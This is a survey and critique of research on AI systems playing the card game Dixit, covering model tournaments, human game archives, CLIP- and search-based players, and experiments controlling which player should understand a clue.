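When the software replaces an unusable reply with a fixed choice such as "card 1", the effect is the same as choosing a card at random, provided the cards have been shuffled. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that a limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) had caused empty replies, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves.

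Ahuja and colleagues allow 8,192 tokens and raise the limit if a reply is cut short, but none of the three papers on full games gives a rule for replies that remain unusable. For their early panel of four model judges, Kommers and colleagues discarded votes they could not read. All four judges returned valid votes in only 76% of rounds. The average number of valid votes was nearly the same for every clue writer, human or model, so the discarded votes did not favour anyone, though they could still have lowered everyone's rate of partial success.

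The form of the question affects how well models vote, even when every answer is valid. Mo and colleagues had voters rate each picture separately from 0 to 100, then counted the highest-rated picture as the vote. All six models did 8 to 16 points worse than when they chose among the pictures directly.

### Copies of one model at the table

It is hard for a storyteller to give a clue that one copy of a model understands and another doesn't, and a storyteller's own copy may find its clues unusually easy to understand. In DixitArena, if each model holds two seats, every storyteller in a mixed match plays with one copy of itself and two of its rival. Visual Allusions avoids identical players in its main tournament, but GPT-5 can still play against GPT-5-mini. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control for what related models share through training, and suggest comparing models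 within a family.

Mo and colleagues removed each voter in turn, recalculated the storyteller's score and found only small average changes. They concluded that no single voter dominated the outcome. With three voters, though, this calculation cannot detect a dominant voter. In every partial success, two voters are on one side and one is on the other. Removing the lone voter leaves two who agree, so the storyteller loses 3 points. Removing either of the others doesn't change the score, and no removal can turn a failed clue into a successful one. The average loss is therefore always 1 point per successful round, even if the same voter is the odd one out every time.

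Reporting the loss separately for each voter would fix this. For copies, researchers could use the logs of DixitArena's mixed matches, without running new games, to compare how often a storyteller's own copy finds the target with how often the two rivals do. This comparison is half of the Spark Coefficient.

### Familiar pictures and recorded boards

A model may have seen the cards before. Kunda and Rabkina wanted a deck that was new to every player, but a picture collected from Pinterest may well have been in a model's training data. The official cards are riskier because people have discussed them online since 2008 and a large archive of human clues is public. A model could recall a popular clue for a card instead of judging its audience. Custom and generated decks avoid this at first, but once researchers publish the pictures and game logs, later models can train on them. The safest approach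 is to generate a new deck for each study. Imagen 4 raises a smaller concern, since three of the seven models in Visual Allusions also come from Google and might find its pictures easier to interpret. Researchers could test this with a second deck from another company's generator.

Kommers and colleagues use the official cards because they want to compare models with people. Their 350 boards come from five-player games played online. Each board keeps the target and the four distractors from the original round, and a model writes a new clue for the target. Every model faces the same cards, so no storyteller can gain from a lucky hand or weak opponents. Live games need many rounds to average out that luck.

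The recorded distractors have a drawback, however, because people chose them to match the human clue. On the board with the cloaked woman, four players had searched their hands for a card that suited "Let it go". Had the clue been "A woman in a long blue cloak", they would have looked for women and cloaks, and might have found some. The recorded distractors will usually fit a new clue worse than live ones would, which makes the clue look more obvious. This should affect all six models in much the same way, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but less fairly with the human storytellers. The humans also chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, while the models were given somebody else's choice.

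### What to record

Points alone are not enough to reconstruct a round, because the same score can come from good guessing or good bluffing. A voter who gains 3 points may have found the target while another voter missed it. The voter may also have earned 2 points because everyone missed the target and 1 more because someone voted for their distractor.

The log should show whether each storyteller's clue was obvious, obscure or a partial success. Ahuja and colleagues report all three rates, as do Mo and colleagues under different names. The log should also record each vote with the identities of the voter and the storyteller, because accuracy pooled over the whole table can hide a pair of models that vote correctly only on each other's clues.

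Measuring distraction takes slightly more care, because nobody votes for a distractor when the clue is obvious, however good the distractor is. Ahuja and colleagues measure distraction in points per game, so an equally skilled player scores lower when the storytellers give literal clues. A fairer measure would divide the votes a distractor received by the number of other voters who missed the target.

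DixitArena saves every round, decision and score. Its fixed random seed repeats the deals and shuffles, but the models generate text with some randomness, so a second run would normally produce different clues. A complete log should therefore also contain the hands, the card order, the exact model versions and the raw replies, including unusable ones. With these, a researcher can replay a single decision without rerunning the whole game, for instance by showing the same clue and four cards to a different voter.

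## What archives of human play show, and the first programs built on them

*An internet-assisted Dixit-playing AI* (Vatsakis, Mavromoustakos-Blom and Spronck, 2022) introduced the largest public record of human Dixit games, which contains 116,226 rounds. People played these rounds on the website boiteajeux.net between July 2012 and September 2021, all with the 84 cards of the base game.

### What the archive contains

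According to Kommers and colleagues, the record of each round includes the clue, the cards on the table, which one was the target and the number of votes for each card. For 26% of rounds, it also includes an explanation that the storyteller wrote afterwards.

Vatsakis and colleagues filtered the rounds by hand, removing those whose clue was only a web address or was not in English. They kept clues that were foreign phrases English speakers commonly recognise (such as "carpe diem"), titles of famous works or names. The resulting data is fairly clean. When Kommers and colleagues checked the 19,407 five-player rounds for problems such as duplicate cards and missing votes, only six failed.

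The vote totals do not show who voted for which card, so nobody can use them to calculate a Spark Coefficient or find pairs of players who understood each other unusually well. The archive also omits the storyteller's other cards and which players knew each other. Without knowing who was friends, a reader cannot distinguish a private joke that one friend understood from a clever public allusion that one stranger understood. The trial that Kunda and Rabkina proposed would avoid this problem by admitting only strangers.

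### How often people succeed

Hendrix and Spronck used a smaller collection of 55,101 rounds and 4,222 players from the same website. The average player found the target 45.6% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of cards rose, but the chance of a lucky guess fell too.

| Cards on the table | Average player's accuracy | Random guess, own card excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
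| 6 | 40.2% | 20.0% |

At every table size, people did about 20 percentage points better than chance. Players also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, although some of that must be luck. The collection averages about 50 votes per player, and with that few votes, even equally skilled players would show a standard deviation of about 7 points.

The best available figure for storytellers is still the 60% rate of partial success in the 200 four-player rounds that Kommers and colleagues sampled from the larger archive. A sample this size has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate could be close to the random-voting baseline.

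The voters were clearly not guessing, however. If three voters each had an independent 53.1% chance of finding the target, about 75% of clues would achieve partial success. The actual rate was 15 percentage points lower, probably because some clues were easy for everybody and others were hard for everybody. The earlier formula for correlated votes gives the actual rate if the voters all succeed or all fail together in about one round in five and vote independently in the rest. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures come from different samples and 53.1% is an average over players, who did not all vote equally often.

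### The same clue with another audience

The archive cannot show whether the same clues would have worked on other people, because each clue went to only one group of voters, once. Kommers and colleagues came closest to a second trial when they showed the 200 human clues, with the original cards, to their early panel of four small vision-language models.

The panel's votes put 60.5% of the clues in the partial-success range and the people's votes put 60.0% there, but these were often different clues. The two audiences agreed on whether a clue had succeeded about as often as they would have by chance. The share of voters who found the target in each round was only weakly correlated between them (0.29, where 1 would mean that both audiences ranked the clues in the same order).

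Some of this disagreement is unavoidable with so few voters. Kommers and colleagues simulated two audiences that found each clue equally easy, and the two agreed on success in only about 61% of rounds, with a correlation of about 0.53. A single round's result is therefore a poor guide to how good the clue was, even for an equivalent audience. The real agreement was lower still, which suggests that the models also interpreted the clues differently from the people. This comparison does not show how far two groups of people would differ.

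The votes also don't show why a clue worked. Kommers and colleagues discuss the clue "Colors of the wind...", which sounds like a description of something windy and colourful but is also the title of a song from the film *Pocahontas*. The card shows a woman who supposedly resembles the heroine. A voter who chose that card may have recognised the song or just noticed something that looked like wind. The storyteller's explanation, if there is one, can show what the storyteller meant, but not what the voters were thinking.

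For the same reason, it would be risky to use the archive to decide which kind of clue is best. Suppose song titles succeeded more often than descriptions. Storytellers choose the card and the clue together, so they may save song titles for cards that suit them, or for friends who like the same music. A storyteller who switched to song titles when playing with strangers might gain nothing.

### What people's clues are like

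The archive is much better evidence of what people do. On the 350 boards that Kommers and colleagues used for their main comparison with models, human clues averaged four words, and 10% were longer than seven. In a separate sample of 2,000 human clues, 46% had more than four words, so the four-word limit that Kunda and Rabkina suggested as an example would have ruled out nearly half of them.

Hendrix and Spronck sort clues by how many steps separate them from the picture. One example card shows a man in a top hat, a stairway and a reflection in water. A one-layer clue refers directly to something in the picture. It can describe the action, name a film that the scene resembles (*The Truman Show*), use a synonym ("vampire" for the man) or include an object's name in an unrelated phrase, as in "is your file in the cloud?"

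A two-layer clue refers to something that in turn refers to the picture. "Cue the sun" is a line from *The Truman Show*, and "Transylvania" suggests a vampire, which suggests the man. These clues are harder because a voter has to recover the missing step. Hendrix and Spronck say that players do not use clues with three or more layers in practice, but they give no counts for any type.

### Voting with a search engine

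Hendrix and Spronck used this classification to design their voting program. It never looked at the pictures. For each clue, it tried three methods in order:

1. It searched a list of earlier clues for the same wording. If storytellers had used that clue for a card now on the table, it voted for the card they had used it for most often.
2. If that failed, it searched Google for the clue and looked for a Wikipedia or Goodreads page among the top results. If earlier clues had led to the same page, it voted for the card they had referred to. This is how a program can connect a film quotation with the film's title without understanding either.
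3. If that failed too, it compared the words in the clue with words associated with each card. These came from old clues, storytellers' explanations and a handwritten list of what each picture shows. Words counted for more if they were common for one card and rare for the others.

The program's accuracy depended heavily on its method. The best version voted correctly on 44.7% of 5,510 test clues, close to the average human player's 45.6%.

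| Method | Clues decided this way | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same clue used before | 894 (16%) | 68.7% |
| Same web page found before | 882 (16%) | 66.2% |
| Word comparison | 3,734 (68%) | 33.8% |

About one clue in six exactly repeated a clue another storyteller had given for one of the cards on the table. The program did very well on these and on familiar references, but was wrong about two thirds of the time on everything else. With a new deck, it would have no earlier clues to match.

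The comparison with people is also inexact. A human voter can rule out their own card, but the program, as Hendrix and Spronck describe it, chose from every card on the table, which lowers its chance of a lucky guess from about 27% to 21%. The human average gives too little weight to four-player games, where voting is easiest, and weighting the figures by how common each table size was raises it to about 47%. These two corrections would shift the comparison in opposite directions, so the gap of 0.9 points does not mean much.

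Using more text from the web made the program less accurate. An earlier version compared each card's words with all the words on the page that Google found. It was right only about 31% of the time when it did this, and its overall accuracy fell from 43.9% to 43.0% when it used ten search results instead of one. The program also did poorly on clues that described a whole situation. Players used "always look on the bright side of life" for various cards, often without meaning the Monty Python film it comes from, so finding the film didn't help the program pick the right card.

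Vatsakis and colleagues worked on the same voting task with the larger archive. According to Kommers and colleagues, this work also combined records of human play, language processing and internet search.

### Matching text to pictures with CLIP

The next programs could process the pictures directly, using a neural network called CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers and a piece of text into another list of the same length. Its developers trained it on a huge number of captioned pictures from the internet so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists and mismatched pairs would not. A program judges how well a clue fits a card by measuring how similar their lists are.

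This lets a program vote by comparing the clue with every card on the table except its own and choosing the most similar. Like people, it will sometimes pick a good distractor. *Dixit Player with Open CLIP* (Wei, 2023) used an open-source version of the network to match cards with hints in this way. Unlike Hendrix and Spronck's program, this kind of voter can work with cards it has never seen.

The same calculation is a bad way to write a clue, because the phrase most similar to a picture tends to be an accurate caption, which makes it an obvious clue. For the card with the rabbit and three doors, "a rabbit in armour facing three doors" should score higher than "a difficult choice" but is a much worse clue.

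Aiming for a medium score does not solve the problem. "Monty Hall" might get a medium score because it has a strong but indirect connection to the three doors, while "A feeling" might get one because it fits every card slightly. A clue's success depends on how well it fits the target compared with the cards the other players will add, which the storyteller has not seen. A program could estimate this by dealing imaginary hands from a known deck and choosing the best distractor from each. But CLIP would still give the same similarity score whoever was voting, so it could not account for whether a voter knows the Monty Hall puzzle.

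Chang (2024) nevertheless used CLIP to choose clues, in *Dixit AI: An OpenAI CLIP-based Hint Selection Player*. Kommers and colleagues note that Chang, Wei, and Vatsakis and colleagues all evaluated their programs on the archive and did not collect new judgments from people. That is reasonable for a voter, since the archive contains the right answer. It is a more serious limitation for a storyteller, because if the program chooses a clue that nobody gave for that card, there are no votes to show whether some, all or none of the players would have understood it.

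### Small tests with people

Three Japanese studies involved people, but on a very small scale. Iwata and colleagues divided the game into phases, analysed how a person thinks in each one, and imitated those steps with existing tools. They used Google's Cloud Vision to identify what was in a picture, and Wikipedia Entity Vector, a collection of words and names represented as lists of numbers, to measure how closely two terms were related.

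According to Kommers and colleagues' summary, the program did as well as or worse than the human players at giving clues, and worse at choosing cards and voting. The test was a single game of 15 turns. At a table of four or five, the program would have been storyteller only three or four times, so if it matched the humans at giving clues, that could easily be luck.

*An approach to human-like associations based on AI player creation* (Muramatsu, Suzuki and Arita, 2024) extended this work. Its program added the number lists for groups of words found in a picture, then looked for other words close to the total. This let it give one picture several meanings. In questionnaires after the experiment, people found its associations more human-like than those of the earlier program. Muramatsu and colleagues also inferred that people can reach a word with little direct relevance to a picture by making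 two associations in a row, much like Hendrix and Spronck's two-layer clue. They were still working on a program that could do this.

In *Evaluation focused on the relevance of hints for implementing Dixit game AI*, Tanzawa, Tsubokura and colleagues (2023) rated how relevant hints were to individual cards, to try to measure what a storyteller has to control. According to Kommers and colleagues, the study covered 20 cards and compared three human hint writers with one AI system. The AI's hints had the lowest median relevance and varied the most.

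Low relevance can be acceptable in Dixit, because a highly relevant hint may be too obvious. The variation is more worrying, because a storyteller whose hints are either too obvious or too obscure scores very little, even if their average relevance is reasonable.

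## Tournaments between models

Three research groups have run tournaments in which models play every role in Dixit. Models that do well on other tests generally scored the most points here too, but nearly all of them did badly as storytellers. The average model scored on 22% of its storytelling turns in one tournament and 28% in another. People in the archive scored on 60% of theirs, and a storyteller would score on about 67% if the other players voted at random.

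| | Six-player system | DixitArena | Visual Allusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 20 | 21 | 100 |
| Rounds | At most 220 | 504 | About 1,490 |
| Storyteller turns per model | At most 40 | About 84 | About 210 |
| Storyteller success, worst to best model | Not reported | 14% to 32% | 23% to 40% |

### Total points and general ability

Balepur and colleagues ran 20 games, each with the same five models and a random player. They compared the results with two public leaderboards: OpenVLM, which combines scores from many vision-language tests, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

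| Player | Average points | Average finishing position | Place on OpenVLM | Place on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.25 | 1.725 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.55 | 2.050 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.25 | 3.075 | 18 | 19 |
| InternVL2-8B | 22.70 | 3.725 | 30 | 21 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 18.80 | 4.525 | 73 | 25 |
| Random player | 8.85 | 5.900 | (none) | (none) |

Every model easily beat the random player, which came last in almost every game. The five models also finished in the same order as on both leaderboards. A random ordering would match a given leaderboard once in 120 times, so the agreement is probably not due to chance.

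This match was easy to get, though. GPT-4o and Claude were leading commercial models, while the other three were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who expected the commercial models to take the top two places would have had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the full order. The two leaderboards also rank these five models in the same order, so matching both is hardly more impressive than matching one.

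GPT-4o led Claude by only 0.7 points per game, and Balepur and colleagues give no margin of error. If the lead varied by about 5 points from game to game, its standard error over 20 games would be 1.1 points, so Claude could easily come first in a second tournament.

The random player causes a more serious problem. Whenever a model was storyteller, one of its five voters chose at random among five cards and missed the target 80% of the time. The storyteller would therefore still score in four rounds out of five with a clue so literal that all four other models found the card. If each of those models had a 90% chance of finding the target, the storyteller would achieve partial success 87% of the time, compared with 41% if a fifth equally good model replaced the random player.

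These games therefore rewarded accurate captions, which Dixit is supposed to punish. This may partly explain why the ranking matched leaderboards of general ability.

Balepur and colleagues also checked the models' votes. One PhD student judged whether the card a model voted for plausibly matched the clue, and found that it did about 70% of the time for most models and over 80% for GPT-4o. The researchers call this accuracy, but a vote for a well-chosen distractor would also count as accurate, so the figures don't measure how often the models found the target.

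They then sorted the models' stated reasons into four groups: convincing, implausible, based on something that was not in the picture, and no real reasoning (such as repeating the clue). The commercial models gave convincing reasons more often than the open ones. Most of the unconvincing reasons fell into the last two groups.

The totals in Visual Allusions are not very informative for another reason. At least 60% of every model's total came from other models' bad clues. Ahuja and colleagues report average totals from 24.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Subtracting each model's points for storytelling, for correct guesses in successful rounds and for distractors leaves about 16 points, which must come from the 2 points that every voter receives when a storyteller fails.

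Win rates separate the models better. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 41% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%, while the other five won between 18% and 26%. Each model played only about 57 games, so a model of average ability could easily win anywhere from about 15% to 40% of them. Flash won about as often as Pro, although it was a much weaker storyteller, because it scored more points from guessing and distractors.

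The overall scores for DixitArena have a different fault. Mo and colleagues define a model's overall score as the average of its normalised scores across matches, and report 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Flash's scores in the individual pairings run from 22.9% to 28.0%, so they can't average 36.5%. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Mo and colleagues described the overall score as the average of the storyteller and voter scores, but that would give 42.5%. The pairings put the six models in the same order as the overall scores, so the ranking may be sound even though the values are unexplained.

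### How often storytellers scored

At 84 storyteller turns per model, the DixitArena percentages convert to the following numbers of successes.

| Model | Storyteller success | Successes out of 84 | Successes implied by the appendix | Accuracy as voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 32.14% | 27 | 24 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.95% | 26 | 23 | 54% |
| Gemma3-12B | 20.24% | 17 | 20 | 49% |
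| GPT-4o | 19.05% | 16 | 17 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 15.48% | 13 | 9 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29% | 12 | 7 | 31% |
| All six | 22.0% | 111 | 100 | 48% |

Gemma3-27B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by one round. With 84 turns, each of their percentages has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this result doesn't show which model is better. The spread across all six models is stronger evidence of a difference in skill, because if they were equally good storytellers, luck would produce differences this large only about 1% of the time.

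The appendix gives a second set of storyteller scores. Dividing these by 3 gives the number of successes, which differs from the main table for every model. A different number of rounds doesn't seem to explain this, because the appendix's other statistics fit its own counts over 84 turns. The two tables may come from separate runs, although Mo and colleagues describe only one run of 504 rounds. The main result barely changes, with storytellers scoring nothing in 78% of rounds according to the main table and 80% according to the appendix. But the discrepancy matters for comparisons between models, since a difference of four or five rounds is as large as many of the gaps in the ranking.

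Visual Allusions has more turns per model, which reduces the margin of error to 6 or 7 points.

| Model | Obvious | Partial success | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.3% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 37.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 24.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.4% | 22.8% | 2.8% |
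| GPT-5-mini | 75.6% | 22.5% | 1.8% |

Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better storytellers than the other five models, but the data don't show which of the two was better. Gemma-3-27B also came first in DixitArena, which used different pictures, instructions and opponents, so its good result is probably not due to chance.

No model in either tournament came near the 60% that people achieved, although the comparison is rough because people played with different cards and voters. In Visual Allusions, most failures were clues that everybody understood.

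A storyteller can avoid describing the picture and still give it away by not considering which other cards the clue might fit. GPT-5 chose a card with a many-headed dragon and gave the clue "Too many heads of department". Ahuja and colleagues cite this as an example of how literal the clues tend to be, but it is a pun. The card was easy to identify because few other pictures have too many heads.

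Obscure clues were much more common in DixitArena than in Visual Allusions. Mo and colleagues show the split between obvious and obscure clues only in a chart, but the voting accuracy puts bounds on it. Voters found the target 48% of the time. In 22% of rounds, one or two of the three voters were right, and these partial successes contribute 7 to 15 percentage points of the 48%. The rest comes from obvious clues, which all three voters solve, so these made up 33% to 41% of rounds. That leaves 37% to 45% for obscure clues, compared with 8% or less for every model in Visual Allusions.

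Models can fail by giving clues that are too obscure as well as too literal. In DixitArena, a Qwen model described "a knight in shining armor on horseback" and everyone found the card. Gemma3-12B gave the clue "A forgotten trophy, watching over a curious secret", and nobody found the card, including another copy of Gemma3-12B. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Mo and colleagues ask for metaphorical and emotional language, and a model can follow that request with a clue that has very little connection to its card. Nobody has tested this by running the two sets of instructions in the same environment.

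### Memory of earlier rounds

A storyteller that remembered earlier rounds could learn from the votes that its clues were too obvious. Ahuja and colleagues tested this in their three-player games. Each of three models played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 20 games without memory and another 20 with a record of the last three rounds.

| Storyteller | Obvious, no memory | Obvious, with memory | Partial success, no memory | Partial success, with memory |
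|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 90.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 81.1% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 76.4% | 6.7% | 19.1% |

Memory made no difference to GPT-5's success rate, but it more than doubled Gemini's and nearly tripled Claude's. Each percentage is based on roughly 120 clues, so the two improvements are probably real. Gemini and Claude still failed more than four times out of five, even though they had seen the results of their recent clues.

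The rates in this experiment are much lower than in the main tournament, possibly because of the number of players. Ahuja and colleagues mention only one card per player, whereas the official three-player rules have each voter add two. If each voter added only one, they had just two cards to choose from after ruling out their own. The target would then be much easier to find, and even random voting would give the storyteller a success only half the time.

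### Do smaller models tell better stories?

Mo and colleagues conclude that smaller open models often excel as creative storytellers, while larger commercial models are better at voting. Their table gives little support to the claim about storytelling. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had the lowest storytelling success rate of the six, and Gemma3-27B did better than the smaller Gemma3-12B. The four open models together scored on 69 of 336 turns (21%), and the two commercial models on 42 of 168 (25%). Using the counts in the appendix, these rates are 18% and 24%.

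"Creative" could also mean imaginative rather than successful. Student raters found the two Gemma models' clues the most creative and gave the lowest ratings to the two Qwen models, which are also open. The evidence fits a difference between model families at least as well as a difference in size.

Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, gives successful clues more often than some much stronger models. In Visual Allusions, its success rate was almost 16 points higher than GPT-5's, far more than the margin of error, and it was the only one of the seven models that did not use extended reasoning before answering. It is unclear how much of this result reflects skill, because Gemma-3-27B also had the highest rate of obscure clues. Some of its successes may have come from clues that matched their cards poorly and happened to lead only one or two voters to choose another card.

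Visual Allusions also allows three comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same company. The larger model did clearly better in only one of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro beating Flash by 11 points. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini by 2 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost to Haiku by 1, both well within the margin of error.

Mo and colleagues make a stronger argument from a later test of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its storyteller success rate was 4.76%, lower than that of both smaller Qwen models. They conclude that the weakness is "structural" and that increasing model size won't fix it.

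If this model also had 84 turns, 4.76% is four successes. The 32-billion-parameter version had 13 according to the main table, and luck would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. It had nine according to the appendix, and luck would produce that smaller gap about a quarter of the time. The percentage could also be two successes in 42 turns or one in 21, and Mo and colleagues do not say which opponents the larger model faced. A real drop is possible, since a model that describes pictures more accurately may give more obvious clues. But three models from one family, with so few successes, are not enough evidence to establish a limit on what larger models will do.

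### Why the voters so often agreed

Storytellers can fail because the voters are very accurate or because their votes are correlated. Comparing the actual success rate with the rate expected from independent voters of the same average accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

| | Average voter accuracy | Success if votes were independent | Actual success | Share of rounds in which votes moved as a block |
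|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, four-player games | 53% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Visual Allusions | 84% | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| DixitArena | 48% | 75% | 22% | 71% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for correlated votes. The accuracy for Visual Allusions is an estimate. The points for correct guesses imply that, on average, 1.7 of the three voters guessed correctly when a clue succeeded. Including the obvious clues brings overall accuracy to about 84%.

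In Visual Allusions, most of the shortfall comes from voters finding the target too easily. Even if their votes had been independent, the storytellers would have succeeded only 39% of the time. In DixitArena, by contrast, the voters' average accuracy of 48% was almost ideal for a storyteller, and independent votes would have produced a success in three rounds out of four. The storytellers succeeded in fewer than one in four, so the votes must have been strongly correlated.

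The link could come from a fault in the storyteller, if some of its clues are too obvious and others too obscure. It could also come from voters that interpret clues in similar ways, such as copies of one model, which would mostly be a fault in the choice of voters.

The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce the same pattern of all-right and all-wrong rounds. In Visual Allusions' main tournament, no model played against a copy of itself, and votes were much less closely linked than in DixitArena, where copies shared every table. That fits the explanation that voters are like-minded, but the two environments also differ in their instructions, pictures and models.

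The early judge panel of Kommers and colleagues suggests that the clues are the cause. Its four different models split over people's clues about as often as human voters did, so a panel of models can split when the clue is suitable. But the result doesn't show how three copies of one model would vote.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest voter in DixitArena, found the target 31% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing. If its copies had guessed independently, they would have given it about 16 successes in the 24 rounds it played against itself. It had only 12 successes in all 84 of its turns, or seven by the appendix's count, so its copies must have tended to be right together or wrong together.

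The cause might even be a software fault. If a model often returns unusable answers and the program counts them as wrong votes, many rounds will look as though nobody understood the clue. Mo and colleagues don't report how many votes were unusable. The problem can be large. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their own study of four games, they found that 35.7% of the recorded moves in a word-matching game were artefacts of cut-off replies.

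A direct test would replay the same clues to two audiences, one made up of three copies of a model and the other of three different models with about the same accuracy. If the mixed audience splits its votes more often, similarity between the voters is part of the problem. If both audiences split equally rarely, the clues are probably the cause. Replaying old clues requires only new votes, so this would take much less computation than another tournament.

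### Are models better voters than storytellers?

Mo and colleagues' central claim is that models understand clues far better than they can write them. They compare the 78% of tournament rounds in which storytellers scored nothing with the best model's 75.6% voting accuracy on DixitBench, their separate multiple-choice test. In the tournament itself, however, the best voter was right 54% of the time.

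The two numbers aren't comparable even when using 54%, because chance affects them differently. A voter who guesses at random is right one time in three, while a storyteller whose three voters all guess at random scores two times in three. An accuracy of 54% is therefore well above chance, while a success rate of 32% is well below it. A model could be equally good at both roles and still have very different percentages.

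The two scores also depend on each other. If three voters are right 90% of the time, they cast an average of 0.3 wrong votes per round. Every partial success needs at least one wrong vote, so no storyteller at that table could succeed in more than 30% of rounds. At the 84% accuracy estimated for Visual Allusions, the limit is about 47%. Obvious clues also make voting easier, so the same rounds can produce a high voting score and a low storytelling score.

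This arithmetic doesn't explain the storytellers' low success rate in DixitArena. Voters there were wrong about half the time, which gave storytellers ample opportunity to succeed, and were about as accurate as people in four-player games. Yet the storytellers succeeded about a third as often as human storytellers did. The games do show a weakness, but it may lie partly in how strongly the voters' choices were correlated.

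If skill at writing clues came at the expense of skill at understanding them, the best voters would tend to be the worst storytellers. The correlation between voting and storytelling scores is about +0.5 across the six DixitArena models, mostly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was bad at both, and about −0.5 across the seven models in Visual Allusions. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

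### Newer models

All the models in these tournaments date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The success rates therefore don't establish a limit for current models. Ahuja and colleagues note that newer models appeared after they finished their experiments, and suggest testing them.

Kommers and colleagues (September 2026) ask whether a model like Claude Fable 5 would still give over-specific clues. They did not test one because they limited their study to open models with at most 35 billion parameters. But one of these, Gemma 3 27B, came close to the human level of ambiguity when given detailed advice, and they expect larger models could probably handle the current task. They suggest making it harder by adding more distractors, changing the cards, or telling the storyteller what cultural knowledge the other players share.

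## Experiments that control who should understand the clue

A Dixit storyteller can score 3 points with an in-joke meant for a friend even if the friend misses it and a stranger gets it. If the friend does get it, that could be luck, or the friend may be the best guesser at the table. The longer prompt used by Kommers and colleagues asks for exactly two correct voters out of four, which sets how many players should understand the clue but not which ones.

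A researcher can test whether a storyteller aims clues at a particular player by choosing that player in advance and giving it something the other players lack. That player should then understand more of the storyteller's clues than the others, and the gap should close when the researcher removes the advantage.

### A speaker trained on two listeners

In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained a program to describe pictures so that one listener would recognise them and another would not. They took the idea from Dixit but simplified the game. A speaker writes a caption for a picture, and two listeners each try to pick that picture out of four. Both listeners use the same pretrained network, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, much as CLIP does. They differ only in what they see. The full-view listener sees the pictures unaltered, while the limited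 listener sees them in grayscale, heavily blurred or cropped to the top-right quarter, depending on the experiment.

The speaker's reward is the difference between the two listeners' scores, so it depends on which of them is right:

| Who picks the right picture | Storyteller's points in Dixit | Speaker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full-view listener | 3 | +1 |
| Only the limited listener | 3 | −1 |
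| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Under this reward, the speaker loses as much when the wrong listener guesses correctly as it gains when the intended listener does. If both listeners guess at random, the speaker averages zero, whereas a Dixit storyteller would do quite well.

Singh and colleagues trained the speaker by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a program to favour responses that received more reward. They never showed it an example of a good clue. They adjusted less than 0.1% of its parameters, which helped to keep its English readable, and left the listeners unchanged so that speaker and listeners couldn't develop a private language.

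On pictures of coloured clothes, the captions changed to suit each limited listener.

| What the limited listener saw | Caption before training | Caption after training |
|---|---|---|
| The top-right quarter | "a set of shoes and a t-shirt" | "a t-shirt" |
| A blurred picture | "the yellow jacket with a black hood" | "a hooded jacket" |
| A grayscale picture | "the yellow jacket with a black hood" | "yellow" |

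In all three experiments, the limited listener's accuracy fell to chance. In the grayscale experiment, the full-view listener finished 42 percentage points ahead. Chance is 25% with four pictures, so the full-view listener must have been right about two thirds of the time. Singh and colleagues also prompted the untrained speaker with openings such as "the color of this image is", and the largest gap they report from this was 17 points. This is a weak test of prompting by current standards, because the speaker's language model had not been trained to follow instructions.

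The method worked less well on ordinary photographs. The trained speaker again talked only about colour, giving clues such as "A red and white" that could describe many photographs. The gap was just 16 points, and both listeners did far worse than before training.

When Singh and colleagues rewarded the speaker only for the full-view listener's accuracy, it didn't specialise. On the coloured clothes, it mentioned both colours and garments more often. So the need to exclude a listener caused the specialisation.

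The speaker learned to name colours by writing roughly three million captions for the same pair of listeners. Its only input was the picture, and it did not work out what either listener could see. With a listener blind to shape instead of colour, it would presumably keep naming colours until someone retrained it. Singh and colleagues point out that people adapt to each other after a few exchanges, and that Dixit players usually rely on differences in knowledge rather than eyesight. They suggest creating a difference in knowledge by training one listener on scenes from the Harry Potter films.

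### Two players who share stories

Language models make it easier to control who should understand a clue, because a researcher can give a player new knowledge by adding text to its prompt. In Visual Allusions, Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same ten short stories and had them play against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received none.

The instructions tell each partner which other player has the stories. They also suggest referring to the stories in clues so that the partner understands and the others don't, and thinking of the stories when the partner is the storyteller. A model is therefore given the idea of a private reference, but it still has to connect one of its six cards to one of ten stories and word the clue so that the connection helps only its partner.

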